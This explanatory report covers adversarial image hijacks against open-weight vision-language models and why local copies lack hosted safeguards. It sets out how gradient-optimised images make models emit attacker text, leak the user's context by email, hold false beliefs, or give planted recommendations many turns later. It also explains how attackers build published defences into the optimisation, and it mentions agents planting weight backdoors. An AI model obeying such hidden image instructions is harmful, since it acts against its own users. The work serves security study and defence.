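# Open-weight multimodal models and downstream hijacking: how published adversarial inputs can affect local deployments

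## Open-weight models that read images, and inputs made to mislead them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The weights, also called parameters, are the billions or even trillions of numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds to an input. Many recent open-weight models are vision-language models, which take images as well as text and produce text. A user can give one a photograph, a scanned invoice or a screenshot and ask a question about it.

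Researchers have known for more than ten years that small, deliberate changes to an image can make a neural network misread it. An adversarial input is one that someone has altered, often in ways people cannot see, to make a model behave as the attacker wants. Open weights make such inputs easier to build, because the attacker can work on an exact copy of the model that the victim runs. The attacker can then put the image on a web page or in an email to reach people who run that model on their own machines.

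### What downloading the weights allows

Most people use AI through a hosted service, where the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and can filter inputs and outputs, keep logs, and change the model quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts that episode with gpt-oss-120b, a text model whose weights OpenAI published. People were downloading it more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and OpenAI has no reliable way to recall the copies.

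Someone who has the weights can run the model privately, even without an internet connection. They can inspect every parameter and every intermediate step of a calculation, fine-tune the published base model by training it further on new data, and pass copies on. There are good reasons to want these abilities. Amazon (2026), announcing its open-weight model Ergo, reported that customers wanted to run models on their own hardware or adapt them to their own data. Casper and colleagues note that the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 let outsiders do safety research on a system close to the best of its time.

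Attackers have the same freedoms, and the freedom to inspect the model matters most for adversarial inputs. An attacker targeting a hosted service has to send in trial images and look at the answers, which the provider can notice. An attacker with the weights on a private machine can make as many attempts as the hardware allows without anyone else seeing them.

"Open-weight" is a looser term than "open source". Ergo, for instance, is released under Amazon's own licence, which KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) describes as fairly generous but not open source. Licence terms bind businesses that want to build on a model, but they are unlikely to deter an attacker.

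### The parts of a vision-language model

*A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) divides a typical vision-language model into three parts: a vision encoder, a connector (which the survey calls an adapter) and a language model.

The vision encoder turns the image into numbers that the language part can use. Most encoders first cut the picture into small squares. The guide to running *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603* with the vLLM software gives a maximum image size of 1540 by 1540 pixels and squares 14 pixels wide, so a full-size image yields 110 × 110, or 12,100, squares. The encoder computes a long list of numbers for each square, which represents what the square contains, given the rest of the picture.

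Next, the connector converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. In some models the connector is a single matrix multiplication. In others it is a small network that condenses the picture into a fixed number of lists, or a set of extra layers that give the language model access to the image data as it runs. In the usual design, the image data and the user's words then enter the language model as one sequence, and the model generates its answer from both.

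The vision encoder can be a tiny share of a model's parameters. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* page lists 1.05 trillion parameters for the model and 1.6 billion for its vision encoder, about 0.15 percent. The language model gets all its information about an image through the encoder, so an error there affects everything that follows.

Developers have often used an existing image encoder instead of training their own. Training a good one requires a huge collection of captioned images and a lot of computing. In 2021 OpenAI published CLIP, which it had trained to match pictures with their captions. The encoder's output therefore already lined up with language, as builders of vision-language models needed. Liu and colleagues list thirteen models that attack researchers commonly used, of which four share CLIP's encoder and five share one from EVA-CLIP, a later relative. Developers also tend to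 freeze the encoder and train only the connector and the language model, as Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*. A frozen encoder stays identical in every model that uses it, which is one reason to suspect that an image made for one model might also work on another.

That count is from 2024 and covers mostly research models. Large developers now seem more likely to use their own encoders. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni uses the company's C-RADIO encoder, and vLLM describes the encoder in Mistral Small 4 as "Pixtral-style", after an earlier Mistral model. Models may therefore now share encoders mainly with others from the same company, but two examples are weak evidence, and encoders of the same design may have different weights.

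### How many small changes add up

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with three colour values between 0 and 255. An attacker can change a colour value from 130 to 131 without anyone noticing. Text gives an attacker far less scope for such small changes, because there are no intermediate values between one word and another. Ye and colleagues call the image input the weak link because it contains a very large number of values, each of which can be raised or lowered slightly.

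The attacker needs to know in which direction to change each colour value in the image. To make the model give a particular answer, the attacker defines a loss, a number that gets smaller as the model's output gets closer to that answer. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations, so software can work backwards through it to find how much the loss would rise or fall if each colour value rose slightly. The list of these slopes is called the gradient. Developers use the same technique in training to adjust the model's weights, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

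In symbols, and leaving the user's text alone, the attacker looks for a change δ to the image x that makes

L(M(x + δ, t), t′)

as small as possible, where M is the model, t the user's text, t′ the output the attacker wants and L the loss. There is one condition: no colour value may change by more than ε. That limit is the perturbation budget. A common way to state it is in steps out of 255, so a budget of 8 lets each value move by about 3 percent of its range. An attacker who only wants the model to be wrong, and does not care how, instead pushes the output as far as possible from the correct answer.

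Such faint changes can matter largely because their effects add up across the whole image. Suppose an image has n colour values and the loss has a slope of the same size, g, for each one. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the helpful direction, the loss falls by roughly n × ε × g. Random noise of the same strength typically changes the loss by only around √n × ε × g, because about half of the changes help the attacker and half hurt, so they largely cancel. For an image with a million colour values, the designed pattern is then about a thousand times as effective as noise that looks just as faint. Mistral Small 4 accepts images with about seven million values, so the ratio can be larger still. A model can therefore cope with a grainy photograph and still fail on a clean-looking one that an attacker has altered.

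The arithmetic holds only for small changes, because the slopes shift as the image does. The fast gradient sign method, the oldest of the standard methods that Liu and colleagues describe, takes one step without accounting for this. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, recalculates the slopes after each, and pulls the image back whenever it exceeds the limit on how much it may change. A third method, named after Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that achieves the attacker's goal. None of these methods is certain to succeed, and Liu and colleagues list the size of vision-language models as one of the attacker's difficulties, because every step requires running the calculation through the whole network.

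An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much the attack was allowed to change the image. Allowing larger changes makes the attack easier but the alteration more visible. Visibility matters more in some situations than others, because a person might notice odd speckles in a photograph they are looking at but may never see most of the images in a large folder that a model is sorting. Sound is also a long series of finely adjustable values, so the same approach applies to models that accept audio.

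### What the attacker knows about the target

Calculating a gradient requires the weights, and researchers sort attacks by how much of the target the attacker has.

An attacker has white-box access when they know the target model's parameters, as anyone attacking an unmodified open-weight download does from the start. Ye and colleagues associate white-box access with controlled research settings and regard black-box access, where the attacker knows nothing of the model's internals, as closer to real conditions. That is fair for hosted services, but for open-weight models white-box access is the more realistic case.

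Grey-box access lies between white-box and black-box access, and definitions vary. Ye and colleagues define it as knowing things like the model's architecture but not its parameters. Liu and colleagues include an attacker who can compute gradients for the vision encoder alone. For open-weight models, grey-box access is best understood as the partial case that matters most, in which the victim runs a private fine-tuned version of a public base model and the attacker has the base model's parameters.

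An attacker with black-box access has neither set of parameters. They can either query the target, for example by making random changes to an image and keeping those that help, or build the image on a different model and rely on transfer, which means that an input made for one model also succeeds on another. Someone who posts an image for strangers to find can only rely on transfer, because they cannot send test queries to computers they don't know about.

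Even an attacker with white-box access does not know what the user will ask, whether the user's software will shrink the image first, or whether the user is running a compressed copy of the model. Qwen's *Collections* page on Hugging Face, for instance, shows an 8-bit edition of one of its newest models, which saves memory by storing each parameter with less precision. Compression does not always change the part that processes images, though. In the 8-bit release of Mistral Small 4, the vision encoder and connector stay at 16 bits.

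### The models in use in late 2026

Several of the strongest open-weight models, but not all, now read images. In early November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its flagship, which TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes as multimodal, meaning that it accepts more than text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face has the label "image-text-to-text". Mistral had released its own multimodal flagship in October, according to its announcement, *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*. Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, takes only text. It cannot process images or screenshots, according to KIberblick, and Amazon's *Ergo* page on Hugging Face has the label "text generation". An adversarial image is therefore no threat to Ergo itself, though it could affect another model that describes pictures for it.

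Smaller models matter at least as much here, because more people can run them. Alibaba designed Qwen4-35B-A3B for local deployment, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026), and released the weights in early December. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni also accepts video and audio, with a separate encoder for speech, according to HKU SPACE's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano Omni model now available on Amazon SageMaker JumpStart*.

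| Model | Developer | Parameters, total | Parameters, active | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | about 104 billion | text, images |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | text only |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | text, images |
| Mistral Small 4 | Mistral AI | 119 billion | 6.5 billion | text, images |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | Alibaba | 35 billion | 3 billion | multimodal |
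| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Nvidia | 30 billion | 3 billion | text, images, video, audio |

The "active" column gives the share of the network used for each piece of input. A low figure makes a model fast, but the machine still has to store the whole network. At one byte per parameter, the Qwen model needs about 35 gigabytes, which a well-equipped workstation can hold. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per parameter. The smallest download of Ergo is 626 gigabytes, according to TrustList's *Ergo* entry, and organisations will probably find it hard to run on their own premises, according to LeMagIT's *Amazon Ergo* (2026). Local deployment can therefore mean running a model on one person's desktop or in a company's server room, but the largest models are almost entirely limited to server rooms.

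It is hard to know how many people run these models. In August 2026 the state-owned newspaper China Daily ran the headline *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model*. But Qwen is a large family of models, and a download doesn't show that anyone uses the model or gives it images. One automated system may download the same files many times, and a whole company may use a single download. Local copies send nothing back to the developer, and Casper and colleagues list this poor visibility among the basic difficulties of managing open-weight models.

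Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, but those estimates date from 2024 and 2025. The gap now depends heavily on the task. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its general index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called this the first time that a model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had scored so well against the frontier. Amazon's December comparison is mostly about coding and does not test how well models read images. In it, Kimi scored 77.9 percent on one public programming benchmark, slightly ahead of every closed model, including Claude Fable 5.2 at 75.2. On Amazon's own set of very long tasks, however, Fable 5.2 completed 72.6 percent, Ergo 20.5 and Kimi 13.1.

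## What a hijack is and how an image can carry one

A hijack is an adversarial input from a third party that makes a model act against the person using it. Suppose someone finds a photograph of a bridge online and asks a model on their own computer where the bridge is. If an attacker has altered the photograph so that the model replies with a link to the attacker's website, the attacker has hijacked the model.

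An attacker who controls what a model writes can also control what it does, because assistants usually send emails or run searches by writing commands in a fixed format that other software carries out. *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has access to its user's private data, looks at web pages that anyone could have written, and can send emails. An image that controls this assistant's text can also control the emails it sends. *AVERT* (2026) tests a defence against such images. Some of its test images force the assistant to write a fixed sentence or email the user's question to the attacker. Others leave the helpful answer in place and add spam, a malicious link or a command to delete all emails.

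Researchers use the word "hijack" in broader and narrower senses. Bailey and colleagues count a jailbreak image as a hijack even when users load it themselves. *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) treats jailbreaking, hijacking and hallucination as separate aims. The narrower sense suits local deployment better because users who jailbreak a model on their own machine have chosen the result, unlike users whose model is hijacked.

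### How a hijack differs from similar attacks

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants the model to produce something it was trained to refuse. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2026) also distinguishes jailbreaks from hijacks by whether the attacker is the user or someone else. Bailey and colleagues used the same method for both. With a jailbreak image that differed from the original by at most 8 steps out of 255, the model LLaVA complied with 92 percent of harmful requests, compared with 4 percent with the unaltered image. People who have a model's weights have less need of such images because they can often fine-tune the model to stop refusing.

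A misperception attack causes a model to misidentify what an image shows. Bailey and colleagues describe this as changing the data in an image, whereas a hijack hides instructions there. One way to do this is to alter a picture until the vision encoder's output resembles its output for another picture. The model then answers the user's question normally, but based on false information.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a model's weights that is triggered by a chosen pattern in the input. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly*, reports that researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook universities had AI agents plant backdoors in five small open-weight models by editing as little as 0.0003 percent of the weights. The attack succeeded 93 to 100 percent of the time on the content-moderation models among them. A backdoor of this kind can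 affect only people who download the altered model file, whereas a hijack works on the developer's genuine file because everything the attacker adds is in the image.

Backdoors are also harder to remove than hijacking images, since deleting the image from the conversation usually ends the attack. *EvolvAttack* (2026) studies a backdoored agent that keeps a memory of its past work. At the thirteenth round a defence deleted every malicious entry in that memory, but the model wrote new ones and the attack eventually succeeded every time.

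An attacker can also write instructions in an image, such as a line of small print telling any AI to recommend a certain product. This is a form of prompt injection. The attacker and the victim are the same as in a hijack, but the attacker needs neither gradients nor weights because the model reads the words as ordinary text. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) used such text against closed models and, with no defence in place, succeeded in 47 percent of trials on GPT-5.5, 47 percent on Opus 4.7 and 85 percent on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A person or a text-recognition program may find the words, whereas faint changes spread over a whole photograph usually contain no words to find.

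### Cases near the boundary

Whether an image is a jailbreak or a hijack depends more on whether the user wanted its effect than on who made it or whether the user loaded it deliberately. Suppose a user downloads an image that a stranger has advertised as a jailbreak, and it works. This is a jailbreak even though the stranger made the image, because the user wanted the effect. If the image also makes the model email the user's questions to the stranger, which the user didn't ask for, it is a hijack as well.

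A seller might alter a product photo so that a shopping assistant mistakes a plastic watch for a steel one and recommends it. This is a misperception attack, even though a third party caused it and the buyer loses money, because the assistant is still comparing watches by the buyer's criteria and only has the facts about one of them wrong. It would be a hijack if the photo made the assistant recommend the watch regardless of what the buyer had asked for.

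One rough test for a hijack is to leave the image in the conversation and ask about something unrelated, such as train times. If the image changes that answer, the attacker controls more than the model's interpretation of the picture. But an unchanged answer doesn't rule out a hijack, because the attacker may have designed the image to affect answers on only one topic.

Schlarmann and Hein built images that leave the model behaving normally until the user asks, for instance, which stock to buy, and then make it give the attacker's answer. This resembles a backdoor, and Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) write in *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache* that the image plants a "hidden backdoor". But it is a hijack, because the model's weights are unchanged and the original attack never succeeded when Dobre and colleagues stopped the model from using the image at the moment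 of the stock question. The hijack is harder to notice because it is harmless most of the time.

### Behaviour Matching: one image for many questions

An attacker who posts an image online doesn't know what prompt a user will enter with it. Bailey and colleagues address this with a method they call Behaviour Matching. The attacker first defines the behaviour they want as a rule, B, that gives the desired answer to any prompt. A rule for advertising a website can give the same sentence every time, while a rule for stealing what the user types gives an email command containing the user's prompt, so the desired answer changes with each prompt.

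The attacker then collects a large set C of ordinary prompts and looks for the change δ to the image x that makes

Σ L(M(x + δ, t), B(t)), added up over every prompt t in C,

as small as possible. M is again the model and L the loss.

The loss depends on how probable the model makes the desired answer. A language model writes in small pieces called tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. The attacker's software supplies the desired answer up to some point, looks up the probability of the correct next token, and takes the negative logarithm. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The software does this for each token in the answer, works out the gradient, and adjusts the image slightly. After repeating this many times, it rounds the colour values to whole numbers so the result is an ordinary image file.

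Adding up the loss over many prompts helps the image work on questions the attacker never tried. An image made for a single prompt can exploit its exact wording and may fail when the user asks something else. For each prompt, the slope for each colour value has a part shared by all the prompts and a part specific to that prompt. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, they mostly cancel when added, so over 52,000 prompts the shared part grows 52,000 times and the specific part only about 230 times. The search therefore favours changes that help with almost any prompt.

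This is a simplification, but tests support it. Bailey and colleagues made their images using 52,000 instructions from the public Alpaca dataset, then tested the images on 1,000 other instructions from the same dataset. With changes of up to 32 steps, the model produced the attacker's sentence every time. The test instructions resembled those used to make the images, so the results don't show that the images would work equally well in the middle of a long conversation or on very different requests.

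### Prompt Matching and the Eiffel Tower

Some behaviours are hard to describe by listing desired answers. Bailey and colleagues wanted LLaVA to respond as though the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. To specify this with a list, an attacker would have to write thousands of questions and answers consistent with the move, about directions, nearby restaurants, the local river and so on. It is much easier to write one instruction telling the model to treat the move as a fact.

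Prompt Matching uses the model's own response to such an instruction as the target. Let p be the instruction and I an ordinary image. The attacker looks for an altered image that satisfies

M(x + δ, t) ≈ M(I, p + t)

for every prompt t, where p + t means the instruction followed by the user's prompt. In other words, the model should respond to the altered image alone as it would respond to the written instruction.

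The method compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the words the model writes, which would be of little use for most prompts. A model that has just read about the Eiffel Tower's move will still say that the capital of the United States is Washington. But its probabilities may shift slightly, and over tens of thousands of prompts those shifts give the search a good deal of information about the instruction. The researchers also added 30,000 prompts that asked the model to repeat its previous sentence, presumably because the hidden instruction affects those answers much more strongly.

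A more direct approach would be to alter the image until the numbers the model uses to represent it match those for the written instruction. Bailey and colleagues tried this informally and, like an earlier team, found that it didn't work. The numbers that represent images are too far from those that represent text. Prompt Matching avoids this problem because it compares only the model's outputs.

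The altered picture showed a village in France. With the best version, LLaVA not only repeated that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome but also answered "the Tiber" when asked which river runs beside it. These false answers did not come from misreading the image, since the village has nothing to do with the tower.

### Results on LLaVA

Bailey and colleagues ran these tests in 2023 on a version of LLaVA that combined OpenAI's CLIP encoder with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. That model was among the best open vision-language models of its time but is now several generations old.

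| Largest change to any colour value | Fixed string | Leaking the context | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original image) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 40% |
| 64/255 | not tested | not tested | 70% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 85% |

For the fixed string, an attempt counted as a success only if the model's whole output matched the attacker's sentence exactly, apart from spaces at either end, because a garbled web address would be useless to the attacker. Leaking the context was harder, since the model had to write a valid email command and copy the user's words into it. The success rate for leaking falls from 80 to 73 percent as the limit rises from 4 to 8, although any image allowed under the lower limit is also allowed under the higher one. The search evidently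 doesn't always find the best image, so small differences in the table mean little.

Making the model act on a false belief took far larger changes to the image. The researchers tested this on just 20 questions, so a success rate of 5 percent is one question and 85 percent is 17. The paper's summary correctly gives a success rate of over 80 percent for every type of attack, but the false-belief attack reached that rate only when the attacker could change the image without limit. With changes limited to 8 steps out of 255, Bailey and colleagues could make LLaVA say a chosen sentence almost every time but could hardly ever make it answer as if a chosen falsehood were true.

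They also compared the images with a leading text attack of the time, which adds a string of nonsense to the user's prompt. It produced the fixed string in 13.5 percent of tests and never leaked the context. Strict scoring explains part of the gap, because most of the text attack's outputs contained the target sentence followed by a few wrong tokens. Still, a user would be more likely to notice nonsense text than faint changes to a photograph.

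Another set of tests confined the changes to a square patch, as when an attacker controls one picture on a web page and the assistant looks at a screenshot of the whole page. A patch in a fixed position that covered only 7 percent of the image produced the fixed string 95 percent of the time. When the position varied at random, the patch had to cover 51 percent of the image to produce the string 98 percent of the time. The attacker can average over positions just as over prompts, but doing so requires a much more visible change.

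Recognisable shapes appeared in the moving patches although nobody had put them there, including words such as "malware" and "download" from the attacker's sentence. They make it harder to distinguish a hijack from readable text. The moving patches were also the most robust when the researchers added noise to the images or compressed them. None of the fixed-string images made for LLaVA alone worked on BLIP-2, an unrelated model.

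Newer models are vulnerable too. Wang and colleagues tried to force exact sentences from four open models, LLaVA, Phi-3, Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL, and succeeded about 90 percent of the time on average. The usual method, projected gradient descent, had failed on LLaVA, so they switched to a search that uses information from earlier steps and applies the limit on image changes more smoothly. However, they optimized for one prompt at a time. Their results therefore show precise control over the model's wording when the attacker knows the question, which someone who posts an image for strangers usually does not.

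### Visual Memory Injection

An image that forces the same sentence every time would soon make its user suspicious. People also often ask several questions in one conversation, but Bailey and colleagues had tested only one question at a time. Schlarmann and Hein designed Visual Memory Injection to address both problems. An image usually stays in the model's context, the material it can use for its next answer, until the conversation ends, and the attack exploits this.

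In one scenario, an attacker changes each colour value in an attractive picture by at most 8 steps out of 255 and posts it on social media or a stock photo site. Someone downloads it, asks a model about it, and carries on chatting about other things. The attacker has picked a trigger topic and the answer the altered image should make the model give. For example, when the user later asks which stock to buy, the model should recommend GameStop.

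The attacker looks for an altered image x′ that makes

log p(a | q, x′) + log p(y | c, s, x′)

as large as possible. Here p is the probability the model gives to an answer. The first term concerns the normal answer a to the user's opening question q, such as where the photograph was taken. The second concerns the attacker's answer y to the trigger question s, after a stretch of unrelated conversation c.

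Schlarmann and Hein call the first term benign anchoring. Without it, the search can settle on an image that makes the model recommend GameStop whatever the question. They also vary the conversation c during the search, which they call context-cycling. The conversation starts as a single exchange, grows step by step to a set maximum, then shrinks back and starts again. This serves much the same purpose as the many prompts in Behaviour Matching, except that the attacker averages over conversations of different lengths.

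Attacks on Qwen3-VL with parts of the method left out showed what each part contributed. An image made for the trigger question alone failed almost completely after the first turn. Benign anchoring helped, but only in very short conversations. Adding a fixed-length stretch of conversation helped considerably, and varying the length worked best, especially when the trigger question came late.

The main experiments tested three then-recent open-weight models: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B. They used 20 everyday photographs and 20 pictures of lesser-known landmarks. With the landmarks, the attacker's answer recommended GameStop shares or a "National Freedom Party". With the everyday photographs, it recommended a Motorola phone or an Apple iCar, which does not exist. The longest conversations had 27 turns, with an opening question, 25 unrelated questions and then the trigger.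 An attack counted as a success only if the model gave the attacker's answer at the end and had not mentioned it earlier.

The attack sometimes succeeded on every model and for every target, even with more than 10,000 tokens between the image and the trigger question. It also worked on two sets of questions that the search had not used, one of them a single long discussion of holiday plans. Rewording the opening and trigger questions lowered the success rate slightly. Qwen3-VL was generally harder to attack than the older Qwen2.5-VL, while LLaVA-OneVision was the easiest to attack in most of the tests with mixed questions. The images still worked on two fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-VL.

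Schlarmann and Hein scored the conversations by searching for keywords, then asked four people to check a sample. The four agreed with every score and judged 95 percent of the unrelated answers helpful. But the sample came only from conversations that the keywords had marked as successful, so the four did not check how the model behaved in the others.

Some of the published conversations contain odd replies that might make an attentive user suspicious. In one, Qwen2.5-VL replied to a question about organising email that the user could not do it "using this picture". In another, Qwen3-VL recommended an Apple iMac as the user's new car and then explained that it was a desktop computer. At other times the models supported the attacker's answer with invented reasons, and one listed the safety features of an iCar, a product that does not exist.

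Schlarmann and Hein point out that an attack can be useful even if it often fails. The attacker can alter many pictures, test each on a private copy of the model and publish only those that work.

### When the image is no longer in view

Deleting the image stops the original version of Visual Memory Injection, but Dobre and colleagues found a way to make the effect last. As a model processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. The results for later tokens depend on everything before them, including the image. Some software removes an old image to save memory but keeps those later results. The researchers therefore hid the image from the model at the trigger question while searching, so that they would find images whose influence remained in the cache.

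An attack on Qwen3-VL used the same pictures, targets and budget as Schlarmann and Hein. Even with the image hidden, the model gave the attacker's answer in about 80 to 90 percent of tests for the stock and the political party, and in 40 to 60 percent for the car and the phone. The difference may come from the targets or from the pictures, because the product recommendations used only everyday photographs. The rates also fell as conversations grew longer, to about 20 percent for the phone in the longest ones. A similar attack on Google's Gemma-4-12B succeeded in 73 percent of conversations after six unrelated turns.

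To check that the cache was responsible, Dobre and colleagues kept the text of a conversation in which the attack had worked and recalculated the cache with the unaltered picture. The model then never gave the attacker's answer, so the text alone was not enough to cause it.

In longer tests on the stock question, Dobre and colleagues made three altered copies of each picture. When they kept only the most successful copy of each, the attack still worked for 85 percent of the pictures after 100 turns. The average over all the copies was 42 percent. A real attacker could also pick their best image, but would have to do so before seeing the victim's conversation. Dobre and colleagues picked theirs using the same conversations on which they reported the results, so an attacker would probably do somewhat worse than 85 percent.

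## Why a service provider's protections do not reach local copies

The researchers who built these hijacks ran them on open-weight models with little or nothing around them. The altered image went straight into the model and the answer came straight out. A company that hosts a model for its customers can surround it with other software and can replace the model overnight. This is the main reason to think that local copies are more exposed, and the argument has four premises:

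1. Much of what protects users of a hosted model is separate from the model's weights.
2. People who download the weights get none of it unless they set it up themselves.
3. An attacker can study the weights, and any published defence, in private and for as long as they like.
4. A fix helps only the people who install it, and nobody can recall copies that others have already downloaded.

If these premises hold, a hijack that a provider would block or fix within days could keep working on local copies for years. The premises are largely right, but exceptions to them affect how serious the problem is.

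### What a provider can do around a model

Filters are the most direct protection. They are often classifiers, separate AI models that sort inputs into harmless and suspicious. Anthropic uses classifiers to scan all outside material that reaches its browser agent, a model that operates a web browser for the user. They scan for commands in hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons. Other filters check what the model is about to do. In auto mode, the strictest setting of Anthropic's browser products, one layer inspects incoming material and another blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both.

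Providers also watch accounts. Casper and colleagues mention checking customers' identities, monitoring for misuse and enforcing usage rules, all of which depend on the developer controlling access. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it said it would retain all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

Attackers without a model's weights have to send trial images to the provider, and some filters look for these. An ordinary filter judges each query separately, so the thousandth attempt looks no more suspicious than the first. A stateful filter also uses a record of earlier queries to judge each new one. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) traces this idea to defences for image classifiers, which flagged users whose new image was too similar to their earlier ones. As the title suggests,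 attackers can adapt to at least some of these filters. They don't need to when they test images on a private machine, because the provider has no record of those queries.

A provider can also change how it prepares images, such as by shrinking or compressing them differently, without announcing it. Bailey and colleagues found that their hijacks were less resistant to added noise when they changed the image less, so a new resizing method might break some of the fainter ones. Providers can alter text as well. Anthropic announced that it would modify some requests to Fable 5 without telling the user, to avoid helping with the development of frontier models. According to the blogger Zvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it reversed this within 48 hours after strong objections.

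Providers can also change hosted models quickly. In December 2025, OpenAI described an update to the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser, made after its own automated testing found a new class of prompt injection. The update included a model newly trained against such attacks and stronger protections around it.

As a last resort, a provider can withdraw a model. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to a company statement quoted in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026). Willison's script, which sent the model a greeting about once a minute,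 got its first error message at 9:59 pm. The order was an export control unrelated to hijacks, but it shows that a provider can switch off a hosted model everywhere in under five hours.

### How much the protections achieve

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's tests, reports how much such protections add. Attackers tried prompt injections on several models, with and without the protections. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with extended thinking turned on.

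| Model | Browser, model alone | Browser, auto mode | Computer use, model alone | Computer use, input checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 7.14% | 5.11% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 0.82% | 0.46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% | 2.25% | 1.46% |

Auto mode stopped almost every attack in the browser tests, but the extra protection helped much less in the computer-use tests, where the model operates a whole graphical interface. This may be partly because the computer-use tests used only the checks on incoming material and not the layer that blocks dangerous actions.

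Someone who downloaded one of these models, if that were possible, would face the "model alone" attack success rates. Those rates vary widely because of differences in the models' weights. The browser attacks worked on Opus 4.8 almost a third of the time and on Sonnet 5 less than 1 percent of the time. Anthropic trains its models by showing them simulated web pages with malicious instructions and rewarding them when they refuse to comply. A developer of open-weight models could do the same, and every copy would then have the same resistance, even without the service's filters and monitoring.

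Still, resistance to prompt injection may not carry over to images that an attacker has made using the model's gradients. None of the models in the table has public weights, so the tests provide little evidence about such images. Progress in training models to withstand them has been slow. Bailey and colleagues cite a public ranking of defences for small image classifiers, where the best accuracy under attack rose only from 65.88 percent in October 2020 to 70.69 percent in August 2023, with each pixel value changed by up to 8 steps out of 255. Fine-tuning may also weaken any resistance that a developer has trained into a model. Casper and colleagues note that even well-meant fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in a model that was relatively safe when released.

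### Practising in private

Attackers succeed far more often when they can try repeatedly. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 reported by VentureBeat, a single prompt injection against a model using a graphical interface succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. With 200 tries, attackers succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance, at least one of 15 tries would succeed about 95 percent of the time, so attacks evidently almost always fail in some situations and succeed quickly in others.

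Anthropic calls tests like these deliberately generous to the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking, and each further attempt makes them more likely to be noticed. With a private copy of an open-weight model, an attacker can practise without anyone noticing.

The attacker may also be able to guess the victim's setup. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a 293-day internet scan that found 175,108 publicly reachable computers running Ollama, a popular program for using models locally. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families however the researchers counted. Of the compression formats they saw, 72 percent were 4-bit, and one format appeared on 48 percent of the machines. An attacker could test an image on a few common combinations of model and format and cover many local installations. However, only 22 percent of the machines had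 a model that could read images, so most were not open to this kind of attack. The survey also missed every machine that can't be reached from the internet, and SentinelLABS says Ollama normally runs that way.

Published defences are open to the same kind of study. Suppose a program compresses every image before the model sees it, and call that operation D. The attacker can add D to the Behaviour Matching search and make

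Σ L(M(D(x + δ), t), B(t)), added up over the prompts t,

as small as possible. The result is an image that works after compression. If D adds random noise, the attacker can average over many samples of noise, just as they average over prompts. Bailey and colleagues did not build their hijacks to evade defences but warned that later attacks could. They also cite research by Athalye and others from 2018, which found that many defences seem to work only because they obscure the gradient, and fail once attackers find another way to calculate it.

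A provider can keep its filters secret, but an attacker can download any filter that a developer publishes with the weights. A local operator can remove some of the attacker's advantage by choosing an unusual filter or resizing method and keeping it secret.

### Fixes and recalls

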